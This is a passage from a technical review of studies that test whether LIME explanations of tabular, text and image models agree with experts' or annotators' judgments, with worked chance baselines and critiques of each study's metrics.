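For matches on a bank, the correlation was reversed. The specialists treated such a match as uninformative or as a reason to stop the payment, while both models had apparently learned to associate it with releasing the payment. When several explanation methods show the same reversal in two different models, the most likely cause is what the models learned. If so, LIME would score worse against the specialists' ratings here because it described the models correctly.

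The second feature, "Unique Lists", records how many internal datasets contain information from the payment. The specialists called it irrelevant in 96% of cases. Jakobs and colleagues counted how often each method gave it a weight within 0.01 of zero. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP with zeros were among the closest to the specialists overall but among the worst on this count. LIME came fourth of five on the forest and last of six on the network.

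The all-zero baseline may also have caused this reversal. "Unique Lists" is a count that is probably rarely zero, so nearly every payment differs from the baseline on this feature. Most payments would differ little from a baseline based on typical training data. The fixed cut-off of 0.01 is also hard to interpret, because LIME's coefficients and the other methods' weights are on different scales.

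Even the methods that did best on this test gave the feature some weight for many payments, which Jakobs and colleagues take as a sign that the models sometimes used it. If the models did use it, an explanation that gives it zero weight matches the specialists' view but misdescribes the model. The researchers suggest using the result for debugging instead, by training the model to rely less on features that specialists consider irrelevant.

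### Physicians grading explanations for pneumonia

Several groups have evaluated LIME on clinical models, including Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*. The study by Tajgardoon and colleagues is especially useful because it hid fabricated explanations among the real ones.

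Tajgardoon and colleagues' model predicted whether a patient with pneumonia would have a "dire outcome", meaning death, a serious complication or certain emergencies that required intensive care. Three physicians each reviewed 40 patients. For each patient, they saw the clinical findings, the true outcome, the model's prediction and six features with weights from LIME. They marked whether they agreed with each feature, and were told to disagree if the size or direction of its effect looked wrong. In 10 of the 40 cases, the researchers had replaced the names and values of LIME's six strongest features with those of the six weakest, but kept the original weights. The physicians knew that some explanations were fabricated, but not which ones.

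A majority of the physicians agreed with 141 of the 180 features in real explanations (78%) and with 31 of the 60 in fabricated ones (52%). The overall gap hides a large difference between the two groups of patients:

| Patients | Real explanations | Fabricated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Dire outcome | 81% (73 of 90) | 27% (8 of 30) |
| No dire outcome | 76% (68 of 90) | 77% (23 of 30) |

For patients who did well, the physicians accepted LIME's weakest features as readily as its strongest, probably because almost any normal finding looks like a sensible reason to expect a good outcome. A normal potassium level, for example, is reassuring whether or not the model used it. For patients who did badly, a feature had to point to something wrong to be acceptable, and few of the fabricated ones did.

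Randomly chosen features could easily have scored higher than the 52% for the fabricated lists, because a random draw from the 41 variables would include some that LIME ranked highly, while the fabricated lists contained only the bottom six. The fabricated lists also gave large weights to minor features. A physician who accepts that a patient's sex has a tiny effect would still reject it when it carries the weight of the strongest predictor. A fair random comparison would draw six features at random and show each with its own weight. The study also lacks the data to calculate an overlap score, because the physicians never listed the features they would have chosen.

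LIME's lists were also very repetitive. Lung status and headache appeared in all 30 real explanations, and eight variables filled 173 of the 180 places. The study therefore tested a small set of variables many times over, though their values and directions could differ between patients. This weakens the significance test, which treats the 240 judgments as independent. (The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 19.76, whereas the published counts give 15.8. Either would be significant if the judgments really were independent.)

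Headache accounts for most of the disagreement with LIME. Leaving it out raises agreement with the real explanations from 78% to 93%, so a majority of the experts must have accepted headache in only one or two of its 30 appearances. Standard severity scores for pneumonia don't include it either. But almost all of the models that Tajgardoon and colleagues trained used headache as a predictor, perhaps because of something peculiar to the Pittsburgh patients in the data. The model probably did rely on headache, as LIME indicated. Tajgardoon and colleagues could have checked this directly by reading the model's coefficients, because it was a logistic regression.

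The choice of cases also favoured agreement, because the physicians saw only predictions that were both confident and correct. In cross-validation, only 31% of the patients the model flagged went on to have a dire outcome. The physicians did not always agree with each other. On the real explanations, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for one pair of physicians but 0.24 and 0.01 for the other two pairs. Much of the disagreement was again about headache.

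### A guideline in place of experts

Shah and colleagues avoided asking anyone to mark features by taking them from a Dutch breast-cancer guideline. The guideline names tumour size, spread to lymph nodes, distant spread, tumour grade, age and HER2 status (whether the tumour has high levels of a certain growth-related protein) among the features relevant to treatment. They trained a random forest on 60,000 synthetic patient records to predict surgery and four kinds of therapy, and scored each explanation with

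$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} I_i$$

where $G$ is the set of guideline features. $I_i$ is 1 if a feature of high importance has a positive weight, or if a feature of low importance has a weight of zero, and otherwise it is 0. SHAP generally had a higher median score than LIME across the five treatments, though the paper shows the scores only as box plots.

The formula gives a chance level once we know how the features are rated. If $h$ features are of high importance and $l$ of low importance, and a random explanation gives any feature a positive weight with probability $p_+$ and zero weight with probability $p_0$, then

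$$E[\Gamma]=\frac{h\,p_+ + l\,p_0}{|G|}$$

Shah and colleagues do not list the ratings. If all six features were rated highly important, an explanation that gave every column a weight with a random sign would score 0.5 on average. If it listed only five of 40 columns, picked at random, it would score about 0.06. A score of 0.4 could therefore be worse than chance or several times better, depending on how many features each method was allowed to return.

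The formula also penalises some correct explanations. A low tumour grade may well make chemotherapy less likely, in which case LIME would be right to give it a negative weight. That weight scores zero, because the guideline counts grade as important and the formula requires important features to have positive weights. A feature of medium importance scores zero whatever its weight.

Problems with LIME itself may also help explain its lower score. Its surrogate fitted the random forest poorly for chemotherapy and radiotherapy, and its lists changed more than SHAP's when Shah and colleagues reran both methods. They also had explanations graded from 1 to 10 on qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. SHAP's average was again higher, but these grades have no random baseline either.

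Scores like this also depend on what counts as a match. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* credits SHAP with at least three matches on a model that predicts children's readmission to hospital. One of the experts' five predictors was "a stay longer than a day", and SHAP's top five features included length of stay and "planned the same day". It is hard to reach three matches without counting both of those features, and a stricter reader might count only one or two matches.

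No tabular study from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine LIME, features marked by experts and a random arm. *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024) compared columns chosen with LIME to columns chosen at random on three datasets, repeating each comparison five times. The LIME columns gave a higher R² on all three, by an average of 0.49 on the third. This is decent evidence that LIME can find columns that carry information about the outcome, but the study involved no experts, so it doesn't show whether they would have picked the same columns.

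### Why agreement with SHAP is no substitute

Some recent clinical papers compare LIME with SHAP instead of with clinicians, and treat agreement as validation. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026) reports "100% SHAP-LIME concordance" for the top three of 15 features and calls the combined framework validated. The review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* describes a similar match on heart recordings as "convergent validity", the test-theory term for agreement between different measures of the same thing.

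Li's result is very unlikely to be luck. Two random sets of three features out of 15 are identical once in 455 draws. But the model was a logistic regression, and for models of this kind the two methods should agree almost by construction. Consider a linear model in which feature $i$ has coefficient $\beta_i$. If SHAP fills in removed features from background data, the SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$, the coefficient times the patient's distance from the average. Each of LIME's bins holds a quarter of the data, so Garreau and von Luxburg's wide-kernel formula (average prediction inside the patient's bin minus the average outside it) becomes

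$$w_i=\beta_i(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}})=\tfrac{4}{3}\,\beta_i(m_{\text{in}}-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the feature's averages inside and outside the bin. LIME's weight is therefore about four thirds of the SHAP value for a typical patient in the same bin, and the two rankings will be nearly the same. A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds and not in the probability, so the match is only approximate. Still, the agreement mostly reflects the coefficients, and a cardiologist could find those coefficients sensible or absurd without changing it.

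The methods are not independent measures either. KernelSHAP solves the same minimisation as LIME, but drops the penalty on complexity and weights the altered copies by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features a copy keeps. Weaknesses in the shared approach can affect both methods at once. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, cites earlier work showing that correlated features distort LIME and SHAP alike, yet still treats agreement between them as putting a biomarker on firmer ground.

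Alalawi's own figures are much weaker than Li's. He compared the top five of 12 features for five models and four disease stages, and found overlaps of one to four features. Two random lists would share 2.1 features on average. They would share four or more about 4.5% of the time, so about 60% of sets of 20 independent comparisons would include at least one overlap that high. The range looks much like what chance would produce, and only the average could show otherwise. Alalawi also highlights cholinesterase, a liver enzyme, as a marker of cirrhosis, partly because it was among LIME's top features for three of the five models. If that means the top five, a marker named in advance would make the list for at least three models by chance about 35% of the time. The SHAP results for the enzyme are separate evidence, and this calculation doesn't apply to them.

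*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) argues instead that there is no theoretical reason to expect SHAP, LIME and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature) to agree. The highest correlation it reports between these methods is 0.11. Its claim is too broad, because LIME and SHAP match closely on linear models, but it is a fair warning about complicated models.

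We could infer something about LIME's agreement with experts from its agreement with SHAP if we also knew how well SHAP agreed with experts. For lists of equal length $k$, LIME must share at least $a+b-k$ features with the expert, where $a$ is its overlap with SHAP and $b$ is SHAP's overlap with the expert. If LIME and SHAP share four of five features and SHAP shares four with the expert, LIME shares at least three. Without $b$, we can't calculate this minimum. Even when LIME and SHAP agree perfectly, as in Li's top three, we know only that they match a clinician equally well, which could be on all three features or on none.

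The comparison with SHAP also depends on which version is used. On the SancScreen network, KernelSHAP came second of six on both footrule and cosine distance when it replaced removed features with zeros, and fifth on both when it used training data.

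## Tests on text with highlighted words

For text, researchers have scored both LIME and a random ordering of the words against the same human highlights, a comparison that is missing for records. But most of the people who highlighted the words were not specialists. The evidence is much thinner for medical text, where expertise matters most.

### How people mark the words

In a rationale dataset, annotators label each text and highlight the words that justify the label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven such datasets into a common format. The original highlights in three of them did not necessarily cover all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark everything relevant in a sample of the texts. They hired four medical professionals for Evidence Inference (reports on clinical trials), two fluent English speakers for film reviews, and Amazon Mechanical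 Turk workers for BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages). Only the medical professionals were experts, and only one of them marked each article, so we can't tell how closely two would have agreed.

Crowdworkers also produced the explanations in e-SNLI, as Pham, Bui and colleagues note in *Double Trouble* (2021). In this dataset the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For HateXplain, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected three things for each social media post: a label (hateful, offensive or normal), the community it targets, and the words behind the label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes these annotators as crowdworkers too. (Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark, better known for its images, also includes text.)

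Using crowdworkers is less of a problem for some of these tasks than for others. Any fluent reader can say which words make a film review negative, but it takes training to find the sentence in a trial report that shows whether a drug worked.

### Scoring a ranking of words

Token precision, recall and F1 are the overlap scores defined earlier, counting each word or punctuation mark separately. Intersection over union is another name for the Jaccard index. DeYoung and colleagues apply it to stretches of text and count a match when the score is above 0.5. If an annotator marks "a thoroughly boring film", then "thoroughly boring film" scores 0.75 and matches, while "boring film" scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't. This measure suits models that pick out passages better than it suits LIME, which returns scattered single words.

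Average precision avoids choosing a list length. It goes down the explanation's ranking, calculates the precision each time it reaches a highlighted token, and averages the results:

$$AP=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{|\{j\in M: r_j\le r_i\}|}{r_i}$$

Here $M$ is the set of $m$ highlighted tokens and $r_i$ is the rank of token $i$. If an annotator marked two tokens and LIME ranks them first and fourth, the score is $(1/1+2/4)/2=0.75$. DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures almost the same thing.

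For a random ordering of $d$ tokens, the expected score is

$$E[AP]=\frac{1}{d}\left[H_d+(d-H_d)\,\frac{m-1}{d-1}\right],\qquad H_d=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1d$$

In long texts this is close to $m/d$, the share of tokens that people highlighted. In short texts it is noticeably higher, because a highlighted token that lands near the top by chance adds a lot to the score.

### LIME beat a random ordering in nine comparisons out of nine

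The clearest test comes from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They used e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. For each dataset they trained five copies each of three kinds of model: BERT (a transformer), a convolutional network (CNN) and an older recurrent network (LSTM). They also ran LIME on untrained copies with random weights. Every explanation was for the correct label, even when the model had predicted another, so the highlights and the explanation at least concern the same label.

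These are the mean average precisions:

| Text | Random order | LIME, trained (BERT / CNN / LSTM) | LIME, untrained (BERT / CNN / LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.297 | 0.465 / 0.466 / 0.429 | 0.264 / 0.300 / 0.309 |
| Film reviews | 0.079 | 0.127 / 0.125 / 0.089 | 0.075 / 0.079 / 0.081 |
| Tweets | 0.573 | 0.745 / 0.737 / 0.638 | 0.570 / 0.581 / 0.588 |

The random scores are about what the formula predicts. Putting in the average text and highlight lengths gives 0.28, 0.07 and 0.56.

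LIME scored above random every time, by more than the typical spread between the five copies. It stayed close to random on untrained models, so its agreement with the highlighted words must come from something the models learned.

LIME's advantage over random selection varies a lot. Its chance-corrected scores on BERT are 0.24 for sentence pairs, 0.05 for film reviews and 0.40 for tweets, where 1 is the maximum. The reviews average 835 tokens, of which people marked 56, and LIME's token ranking is only slightly better than a random one. The especially low score for the LSTM on the reviews may be weak evidence about LIME, because the model's F1 there was only 0.57. There is little reason to expect an explanation of a model that has barely learned the task to match human highlights.

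Other methods often matched the human highlights better than LIME did. On sentence pairs with BERT, LIME ranked seventh of nine configurations, and the best, which multiplies each input by its gradient, scored 0.624. But LIME had the highest score for the CNN on film reviews, and unlike several gradient configurations, it never scored below random selection on any dataset.

Some of LIME's advantage could still come from ranking function words low, since the random ordering includes stopwords. The e-SNLI annotators also had to follow rules that a random ordering does not take into account. DeYoung and colleagues explain that when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second. A baseline that put the second sentence's words first would beat 0.297 on those pairs without using a model.

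### ERASER found more influence than agreement

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with random scores on all seven of their datasets. Besides agreement with the highlights, they measured what they call comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when the top-ranked words disappear:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the model's probability for its predicted class $j$, and $x\setminus r$ is the text without the words $r$. The score is the average result from removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn. A high score means the removed words influenced the prediction.

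| Dataset | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random | Influence: LIME | Influence: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (trial reports) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
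| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME's words had more influence than random words on all seven datasets, but agreed with people better than random words did on only four. Of those four, the advantage is large on e-SNLI, which fits Atanasova and colleagues' result, and small on the other three. The table gives no error margins.

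LIME's tie with chance on Evidence Inference is weak evidence against it. This row should be the most relevant because medical professionals marked part of the dataset, but the score probably doesn't use their exhaustive highlights. Those cover about 4.5% of the tokens in the validation articles, while the original highlights cover about 1.4%, which matches the random score of 0.014. The model was also poor, with an F1 of 0.43 on a three-way choice. DeYoung and colleagues used an older network because they could not run BERT on articles that average nearly 5,000 tokens.

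BoolQ has the same problem, because its model reached an F1 of 0.47 on yes/no questions, which is about what guessing would achieve. If the model had not learned where the answers were, a faithful explanation could not have shown where they were.

The CoS-E result is harder to dismiss, because the model chose the right answer from five options 49% of the time. Removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence about three times as much as removing random ones, yet LIME agreed with people less than a random ordering did. But I'd be careful with this result as well, because the random score looks too high. People marked about 27% of the tokens, so a random ordering should score roughly 0.35. The scoring may have covered only part of each text.

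Attention weights, which some neural networks compute as they process text, showed the opposite pattern on the trial reports. They matched the highlights far better than LIME did (0.506), but removing the words with the highest attention left the model's confidence almost unchanged (−0.002). Ranking the methods by agreement alone would therefore have favoured attention weights over LIME, even though they had no measurable connection to the prediction.

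LIME gives each distinct word a single weight, which is also a handicap on long documents because most of ERASER's highlights cover whole sentences. If "pressure" appears in one highlighted sentence and six that aren't highlighted, LIME cannot rank the highlighted occurrence above the rest.

The influence scores are biased in LIME's favour. Pham and colleagues show that tests based on deleting words, including comprehensiveness, favour explanation methods that also delete words, as LIME does. Atanasova and colleagues ran a similar test by masking words, and LIME did worse than random in four of nine comparisons, including all three with CNNs. However, they give only one figure for random selection per dataset, although masking random words should affect each kind of model differently.

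### More natural altered copies did not raise agreement

LIME's altered copies of a sentence are often gibberish, because on average half the words are missing. Pham and colleagues found that such deletions cut a classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences by 16 points. They therefore built a variant that uses BERT to fill each gap with a likely word, so that the classifier receives text closer to normal English.

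Pham and colleagues compared both versions with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated the sentiment of individual phrases. They treated a phrase as important if its rating was clearly positive or negative and it took up no more than half the sentence. Unlike highlights, these importance labels come from ratings of phrases on their own.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Intersection over union |
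|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.483 | 0.688 | 0.568 | 0.319 |
| LIME with BERT replacements | 0.463 | 0.700 | 0.557 | 0.317 |
| Marking every word (estimate) | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

More natural copies left agreement about the same or slightly lower. Training BERT further on film reviews didn't help either.

The paper has no random row for agreement, so the last row is calculated from the share of tokens that counted as important, which was 37% on average. Random selection would have a precision of 0.37, so LIME's 0.483 is about 1.3 times chance. But LIME marked roughly half of each sentence, and marking every token would score nearly as well on F1 and better on intersection over union. LIME did better than random selection on this dataset, but not by enough to make its highlighting very useful.

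The replacements did help on another test, in which Pham and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words from the training and test sentences, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. Accuracy was 92.6% with no words removed. With 30% of the words removed, it was 85.6% when they were chosen at random, 77.5% when LIME chose them and 70.8% when the BERT variant did. The variant was evidently better than LIME at finding words that carry information about the label, even though its choices were no closer to people's.

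### Newer work and newer models

These comparisons date from 2019 to 2021 and involve classifiers of BERT's generation or older. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, discusses LIME under models like BERT, which read a whole text and can be trained to label it. For models like GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which write text one token at a time, its overview lists mostly different approaches, such as prompting for reasoning steps and tracing the model's internal components. LIME needs a number to fit its surrogate to, and a free-form answer has no obvious one. Researchers could use the probability of a particular answer, but agreement scores from 2020 would be a poor guide to how well the resulting explanations match human highlights.

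Human highlights are still used, partly to train models. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes a model whose attention is meant to match the HateXplain highlights, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) averages the annotators' marks on a hateful post into one reference vector. LIME could match people better on a model trained with highlights without having improved, because the model relies more on the words people marked.

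Some of the labels behind those highlights are also problematic. The 2025 paper's model disagreed with 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test labels, and two researchers with experience in hate speech detection judged 335 of those cases problematic. They reviewed only the disagreements, so this is not an error rate for the whole dataset. If a label is wrong, the highlighted words support the wrong answer, and an explanation for the right answer will score lower.

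### Clinicians and medical codes

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, and several research groups have trained models to predict the codes from discharge summaries. In 2018, Mullenbach and colleagues asked a clinician to judge explanations for such predictions. For each of 100 summaries, the clinician read four 14-word passages, each selected by a different method, and rated whether each one was informative about the code.

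*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) lists the published scores. Mullenbach and colleagues' neural network scored 46, a logistic regression 41 and a plain CNN 36. The highest score, 48, went to a method that picks the passage most similar in wording to the code's official description. That method doesn't use a prediction model, so its passages can't explain one. The comparison shows that an explanation can satisfy an expert without being faithful to a model, but it included neither LIME nor random passages.

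Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted the same kind of rating for a new method. It fits simple linear models to the neural network's predictions across the whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a separate model for each case. They had no clinician to rate the new passages, so they trained a classifier to imitate the original clinician. The classifier gave their method 65 out of 99, against 48 for an improved version of Mullenbach and colleagues' network. But it agreed with the clinician on only 67% of held-out passages, and always answering "not informative" would have been right on about 58%. The score is therefore weak evidence of how a clinician would rate the method.

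### Influential words that look meaningless

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME with a random baseline but does not involve clinicians. The researchers used 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict whether a patient stayed in hospital longer than the median, and ran LIME on 20 test cases.

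The researchers removed LIME's top ten words one at a time and recorded the model's confidence, then did the same with randomly chosen words. Confidence typically dropped sharply after the first one or two of LIME's words were removed, but declined gently when random words were removed. After three or four words, further removals made little difference. LIME was therefore clearly better than random selection at finding words that influenced the model, but mainly because of the first few words on its list. The researchers don't say whether removing a word meant removing every occurrence. If it did, common words would have had an advantage over random ones.

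Many of the 200 words in these lists look useless as medical reasons. The most frequent entries included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. After Miok and colleagues filtered out stopwords and symbols, the most frequent words included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder) and "ureteral".

A clinician highlighting reasons for a long stay would be unlikely to mark an underscore, so an overlap score would count it as a miss even though the model may well have used it. In de-identified notes, underscores often replace names and dates, and a longer stay could produce more of them. "Your" may come from the patient instructions at the end of the summary. "No" is less certain, because "no fever" is a good medical reason, but LIME's single-word features separate "no" from "fever".

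LIME's sampling may also explain some of the odd words. Miok and colleagues wrote an artificial patient note and made 500 copies with words deleted. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were nearly nonsense. LIME fits its surrogate to the model's outputs on copies like these, so its weights may partly describe how the model handles broken text, which may differ from how it handles real notes.

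The deletion test by Miok and colleagues can't separate these possibilities, because it also uses broken text. It can't give an overlap score either, because the researchers, not clinicians, decided which words were uninformative. Having clinicians highlight the 20 summaries would be fairly cheap. The medical professionals who marked trial reports for ERASER took 31 minutes per document at an average cost of $13, so at the same rate the work would take about ten hours and cost $260.

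## Tests on images with marked regions

Neurosurgeons and radiologists have judged LIME's explanations of medical scans, while most text studies lack experts. However, none of the image studies below measured how well randomly chosen patches match the marked region, so we have to work out the chance level from the region's size. Where a study doesn't give the size, we can still calculate how large the region would have to be for LIME to do no better than random.

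### From patches to pixels

Researchers usually compare LIME's patches with a region someone has drawn by counting how many pixels in the top patches fall inside the region. They then compute precision and recall over pixels, as they would over columns in a table. Image studies often report intersection over union (IoU), and medical papers also use the Dice score, another name for F1.

LIME can select only whole patches, so even an ideal explanation rarely matches the marked region. *MRxaI* (2023), a test of LIME and other tools on brain scans, used an average of 40 patches per image, so an average patch covers 2.5% of the picture. If a tumour covers 1% of the picture and lies inside one such patch, an explanation showing only that patch has a precision and an IoU of 0.40. If LIME shows five such patches, precision can be at most 0.08.

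Anyone can calculate this ceiling before running LIME. If patch $j$ has $a_j$ pixels inside the region and $b_j$ outside, adding it to a selection raises the IoU only when

$$\frac{a_j}{b_j} > \text{IoU of the selection so far}$$

Adding patches in descending order of this ratio, and stopping before the first one that fails the test, gives the highest IoU possible with these patches.

Smaller patches can match a marked region more closely but are harder to interpret. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, Keak (2026) tried several patch counts on photographs and settled on 100. With 30 patches, some covered parts of both a golden retriever and the road behind it. With 200, the top five were too small to relate easily to the dog.

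### The chance level for a region

As with columns, the expected precision of random selection is the share of patches that the expert marked. If the patches are equal in size, this is the marked region's share of the image, which would be 1% for the small tumour and 60% for a dog that fills most of a photograph. A precision of 0.08 is therefore eight times chance for the tumour and far below chance for the dog.

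Unequal patch sizes complicate the comparison with random selection. Suppose an object covers 20% of a photograph but contains 30 of its 60 patches, because its fine detail produces smaller patches than the plain sky behind it. A random patch then lies on the object 50% of the time, while a random pixel does so only 20% of the time. A fair baseline should therefore select at random from the same patches that LIME chose from.

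A box in the middle of the frame is a harder baseline to beat. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so such a box can score well without using a model.

Raw overlap is still a common measure. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, suggests IoU as one way to report how plausible an explanation of a medical image is. Such reports would be much easier to compare if they included the overlap expected by chance.

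### Photographs outlined by non-experts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) had ten people outline the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. None of the ten were experts on the objects shown, and they saw no explanations while drawing. Mohseni and Ragan combined the ten outlines of each photograph into a weighted mask, then ran LIME on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. Measured against these masks, LIME's precision was 0.39 and its recall was 0.58.

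Mohseni and Ragan take the low precision as a sign that LIME highlighted irrelevant parts of the pictures. Whether 0.39 is low compared with chance depends on how much of each photograph people outlined, which the paper doesn't report. The shared pixels make up 39% of LIME's area and 58% of the human area, so by a rough calculation LIME marked 1.5 times as much of the image as people did. If people outlined a quarter of the average photograph, LIME's precision was about 1.6 times chance. If they outlined 39%, LIME did no better than random selection on either score. The masks are public, so measuring their average size would largely settle whether LIME beat random selection.

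The benchmark's text part does involve experts. Two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted words in 100 newsgroup posts about electronics and 100 about medicine. They marked the words a reader would need to recognise the topic. Mohseni and Ragan give no LIME score for these posts, but someone could compare the words LIME picks with the experts' words and with random words without recruiting anyone.

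Keak's thesis gives enough detail to put a limit on the chance level. It compares LIME with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal gradients to produce a smooth heatmap. The reference regions are ImageNet's rectangular boxes around objects, and Keak kept only images with a single box covering between 10% and 80% of the area. Both methods had to highlight exactly 20% of the pixels, so neither could gain an advantage by highlighting more. The last column is calculated from these limits.

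| Score | LIME | Grad-CAM | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU of highlighted pixels with the box | 0.288 | 0.375 | at most 0.19 |
| Top-ranked pixel falls inside the box | 0.859 | 0.973 | at most 0.80 |
| IoU after drawing a rectangle around all highlighted pixels | 0.553 | 0.592 | 0.10 to 0.80 |

LIME beat random pixels on the first two scores, whatever the average size of the boxes. The third score, IoU, is the least informative, although it looks the most impressive, because a rectangle around scattered random pixels covers nearly the whole picture. The IoU for random pixels is therefore roughly the object's share of the image.

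Random pixel selection is a weak baseline for photographs like these. If an object's box covers 40% of the frame, a central rectangle that lies inside the box and covers 20% of the frame has an IoU of 0.50 with it. LIME's average of 0.288 could easily be worse than the average from always selecting a central rectangle.

Low overlap can also mean that a model needs only part of an object. For cigarette lighters, Keak found that the explanations consistently highlighted the sparkwheel, while the reference box covered the whole lighter. Mohseni and Ragan reduced this problem by asking for the most important area instead of the full object.

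### How LIME hides the patches

Some of the mismatch comes from how LIME hides patches in its altered copies of a picture. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) changed only this step and ran LIME on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using 512 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects.

Hiding patches behind black squares can make a photograph look like a crossword or a maze, and networks of this kind tend to label it as one. LIME then fits its surrogate to predictions distorted by the masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi propose an alternative, "layer masking", which makes the network process only the visible part of the picture. At each layer, it fills the edge of the gap with averages of neighbouring values so that the network doesn't react to a sharp border.

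They measured agreement with an alignment score. For each patch $i$, they added up how far the object mask $m$ exceeds its own average $\bar m$:

$$g_i=\sum_{(u,v)\in\text{patch } i}\bigl(m[u,v]-\bar m\bigr),\qquad \text{alignment}=\frac{\sum_i g_i s_i}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

Here $s_i$ is LIME's weight for the patch. The score is 1 when the weights are proportional to $g$. The paper includes no random baseline, but the expected score from randomly shuffling LIME's weights among the patches is zero, because the values of $g_i$ add up to zero across the image.

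| How the picture was cut | Black patches | Grey patches | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.138 | 0.231 | 0.324 |
| SLIC (compact patches of similar size) | 0.092 | 0.171 | 0.280 |
| Squares of 16 × 16 pixels | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.250 |

With black squares, LIME scored barely above chance. Layer masking raised its score more than twelvefold with the same classifier and outlines. The model's reliance on the background can't explain that difference, so the low scores with black squares must be partly due to LIME. The squares LIME chose with layer masking also had more effect on the model's predictions. Greying out the top 20 left the model's accuracy at 70% when LIME had used black squares and at 33% when it had used layer masking.

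More natural copies therefore helped here, whereas Pham and colleagues found that they made little difference to agreement with people for text. One possible reason is that a sentence with missing words still resembles a sentence, while a photograph full of black squares resembles a different kind of picture.

Layer masking requires access to the network's internal layers, so LIME with layer masking can no longer explain black-box models. The figures also don't show exactly how default LIME would do. According to Keak, the package fills a hidden patch with that patch's own average colour, which changes the image less than black does and differs from the single grey that Balasubramanian and Feizi used. An overlap score for images should always be reported with the cutting algorithm and the fill colour, because together they changed this score from 0.02 to 0.23 even without layer masking.

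### Ratings from ten participants

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) also changed how the altered copies are made, but had people rate the results. GLIME is a family of LIME variants that concentrate their sampling nearer to the original picture. Ten participants saw photographs with explanations from LIME and GLIME, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. They rated how well it matched their own understanding when the model's prediction was correct, and how much it helped them see why the prediction was wrong when it was not.

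| Prediction | LIME | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.96 | 3.37 |
| Wrong | 2.33 | 3.42 |

GLIME had the higher average on seven of the ten correctly classified pictures and on all ten others. Only the first row concerns agreement with people. The participants graded explanations they had already seen, and none of them were random, so we don't know whether 2.96 is a good score. People might give a few random patches on a dog a 2 or a 3.

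LIME may also have been at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues print a formula in which the weight of an altered copy falls exponentially with the number of hidden patches. For a picture with 20 patches, a copy with half of them hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so it has almost no effect on the explanation. The LIME package's default cosine distance gives the same copy a weight of about 0.5. If their experiments followed the printed formula, the participants rated a much noisier version of LIME than most people use.

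The results of their stability test fit this suspicion. When they reran LIME with different random seeds, the top 20 patches from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. If a picture has 40 patches, two random lists of 20 would have an index of about 0.33.

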